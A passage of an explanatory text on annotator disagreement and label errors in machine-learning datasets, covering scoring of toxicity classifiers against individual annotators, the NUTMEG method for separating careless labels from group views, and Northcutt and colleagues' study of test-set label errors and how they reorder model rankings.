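Suppose 66% of annotators label a comment "toxic" and a tenth of all labels are slips. With two classes, the share of annotators who really find the comment toxic is (0.66 − 0.10)/0.80 = 70%. A classifier that predicts "toxic" agrees with the real view of 70% of annotators, the most any single label can match.

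On a popular task of detecting toxic comments, classifiers reach an AUROC of 95% when scored the usual way, against annotators' combined labels. Gordon and colleagues calculate that an ideal classifier, which predicts every combined label correctly, would score only 73% against individual annotators' labels. The two figures are for different classifiers, though the paper summarizes them as a correction from 95% to 73%. The ideal classifier would score 100% by the usual method, so disagreement among annotators lowers its score by 27 points, and a real classifier would presumably score below 73%.

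Applying the same method to object recognition and other classic tasks barely changed the scores. This supports the usual practice of scoring image classifiers against one label, at least for ordinary photographs.

Another option is to predict the full spread of opinions, which preserves more information. But a website must either remove a comment or leave it up, so someone still has to turn the spread into a decision. Xu and colleagues suggest following courts, which issue one binding ruling by majority vote and publish the dissenting opinions with it.

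### Separating careless labels from real disagreement

Keeping all the labels means keeping careless ones too. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) is designed to remove those without losing the views of smaller groups. Earlier methods, such as Dawid and Skene's algorithm, assume that each item has one true class. NUTMEG assumes that each item has one true class for each group of annotators, and it treats each label as the result of the following process.

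1. Every item has a true label for each group, which may or may not be the same.
2. Annotator j pays attention with probability θ_j and then gives their group's label.
3. Otherwise, the annotator picks a label according to their own habits, whatever the item is.

If Ann pays attention 90% of the time and answers "toxic" half the time when she doesn't, she labels as toxic 95% of the comments her group finds toxic (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5) and 5% of those it doesn't. The method infers the most plausible attention rates and group labels from everyone's labels. It can therefore treat someone as reliable who often disagrees with the majority but agrees with their own group.

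Ivey and colleagues tested this on simulated annotators, 80% in one group and 20% in the other, with five labels per item. As the groups disagreed on more items, majority voting, Dawid and Skene's algorithm and three related methods stayed accurate for the larger group but got steadily worse for the smaller one. NUTMEG stayed accurate for both, although less so for the smaller group. Its estimates of how attentive annotators were correlated at 0.81 with the truth, compared with 0.58 for the most similar older method.

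Small groups need many more labels per item. NUTMEG was 92% accurate for a group that made up 30% of annotators with five labels per item, but a group of 10% would have needed more than 15. With five random annotators per item, 59% of items get no label from the group of 10%. With 15, a fifth still get none. Assigning some annotators from the group to every item would be much cheaper than collecting more labels at random.

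The results on real data are mixed. Ivey and colleagues took ratings of how polite or offensive texts are, grouped the annotators by gender, age, race or education, and trained networks to predict each group's ratings. For politeness, networks trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted better than those trained on majority-vote or unprocessed labels. For offensiveness, the methods did not differ significantly. Ivey and colleagues think that people's views of what is offensive don't follow these groups closely. They may also have understated the benefit by scoring the predictions against all the test labels, including careless ones.

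NUTMEG also assumes that all attentive members of a group give the same answer. Someone who sincerely disagrees with their group therefore looks careless, just as a member of a minority does under majority voting.

NUTMEG also cannot distinguish a shared view from a shared mistake. In the earlier example, Ben and Cara both labelled the same ten blurred trucks as automobiles, while Ann labelled them correctly. If we recorded Ben and Cara as one group and Ann as another, NUTMEG would treat "automobile" as the true label for Ben and Cara's group. The labels look the same whether two people share a value or a misconception, so telling these apart requires knowledge about the task.

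### Where a reference label is still needed

We have that knowledge for the trucks. The vehicle in the photograph is a truck whatever people call it, and a toll system that charges it as a car is making an error. Chew and colleagues also accept that it is reasonable to assume a single truth when recognizing objects or handwritten digits. Many medical questions also have a single true answer. Doctors may disagree about whether a scan shows a tumour, but a later biopsy can settle whether the patient has one.

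The cloudy pictures of Mount Fuji are a harder case because labeling them involves both a fact (how much of the mountain the cloud covers) and a convention (where to draw the line between "cloudy" and "obscured"). Bible and colleagues suggest asking annotators for a number from 0 to 100 and deriving the classes from it, which would keep the factual part and let the researchers choose one line for everybody.

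The distinction matters for worst-case label sets, because building one means treating every departure from the reference as an error. Suppose an experimenter built one for offensive comments, with three labels per comment and the majority's view as the reference. On comments that divide the group of 20% from everyone else, at least one of the three annotators would come from the smaller group 49% of the time, and the experimenter would keep that person's label as the "wrong" one. A method would score well on this test by learning to ignore the smaller group. Results from CIFAR-10N do not have this problem, but it would be a mistake to use the same construction for tasks where people hold different values.

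### Errors in test sets

Even when an item has a single correct label, the reference label may be wrong. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used a network's predictions to flag suspicious labels in ten widely used datasets. They showed flagged items to five Mechanical Turk workers each and counted a label as an error if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. About half of the flagged labels were errors by this rule.

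| Dataset | Contents | Labels found or estimated to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| QuickDraw | Sketches | 10.12% |
| CIFAR-100 | Small photographs | 5.85% |
| ImageNet | Photographs | 5.83% |
| Amazon Reviews | Product reviews | 3.90% |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 2.90% |
| Caltech-256 | Photographs | 1.54% |
| AudioSet | Sound clips | 1.35% |
| 20news | Newsgroup posts | 1.09% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs | 0.54% |
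| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 0.15% |

The average error rate is 3.3%, which is a minimum because the workers saw only flagged items. In a closer check of ImageNet, experts also examined 1,000 images that had not been flagged and found problems with 16%. Northcutt and colleagues conclude that the true rate for ImageNet is closer to 20%.

About half of that 20% are images like the man with the flatfish, where the original label and the suggested alternative both fit. Weighting the experts' findings for flagged and unflagged images by how common each kind is gives about 9% of images whose label doesn't fit at all and about 10% that fit both labels.

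Correcting the label errors hardly changed the ranking of 34 networks on ImageNet as a whole. But on the mislabelled images alone, correction moved NASNet, a large network, from first to 29th and the much smaller ResNet-18 from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger networks are better at learning the patterns in people's mistakes and so reproduce them on the test set.

Part of this reversal was inevitable, because a prediction cannot match both a wrong label and its correction, so a network that scores well on one tends to score badly on the other. The corrections were also predictions from a ResNet-50 that workers had confirmed, which may have favoured similar networks such as ResNet-18.

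Northcutt and colleagues simulated higher error rates by randomly removing correctly labelled images from the test set. ResNet-18 overtook ResNet-50 on corrected labels once clearly correctable errors made up 9% of the images, up from 2.9%. On CIFAR-10, a small network overtook a larger one after an increase of about 5 percentage points. Both results depend on the same selected images, so the exact thresholds should be treated with some caution.

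Shared mistakes can favour the wrong classifier in a test set as well as in a validation set. Suppose A, one of the two classifiers with 95% accuracy, calls 32 of the 40 blurred trucks automobiles, and the test labels contain the same 32 mistakes. A then scores 98.2%, and B scores at most 92.2%.

Label errors in the test set are probably too rare to affect the CIFAR-10N results much. Northcutt and colleagues confirmed 54 errors among CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, and the workers agreed on a different label for only 18 of them. Even if all 54 were among ProMix's 366 mistakes, at least 312 of those mistakes would be real.

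Northcutt and colleagues' method relies on a trained network to find wrong labels, and like other such methods, it is least likely to find the errors that people share. Workers looking at the same blurred picture might also approve the wrong label. Northcutt and colleagues recommend making the test labels as good as possible even if the budget only allows cheaper training labels. Correcting shared errors requires better evidence than another vote, such as a sharper copy of the photograph.
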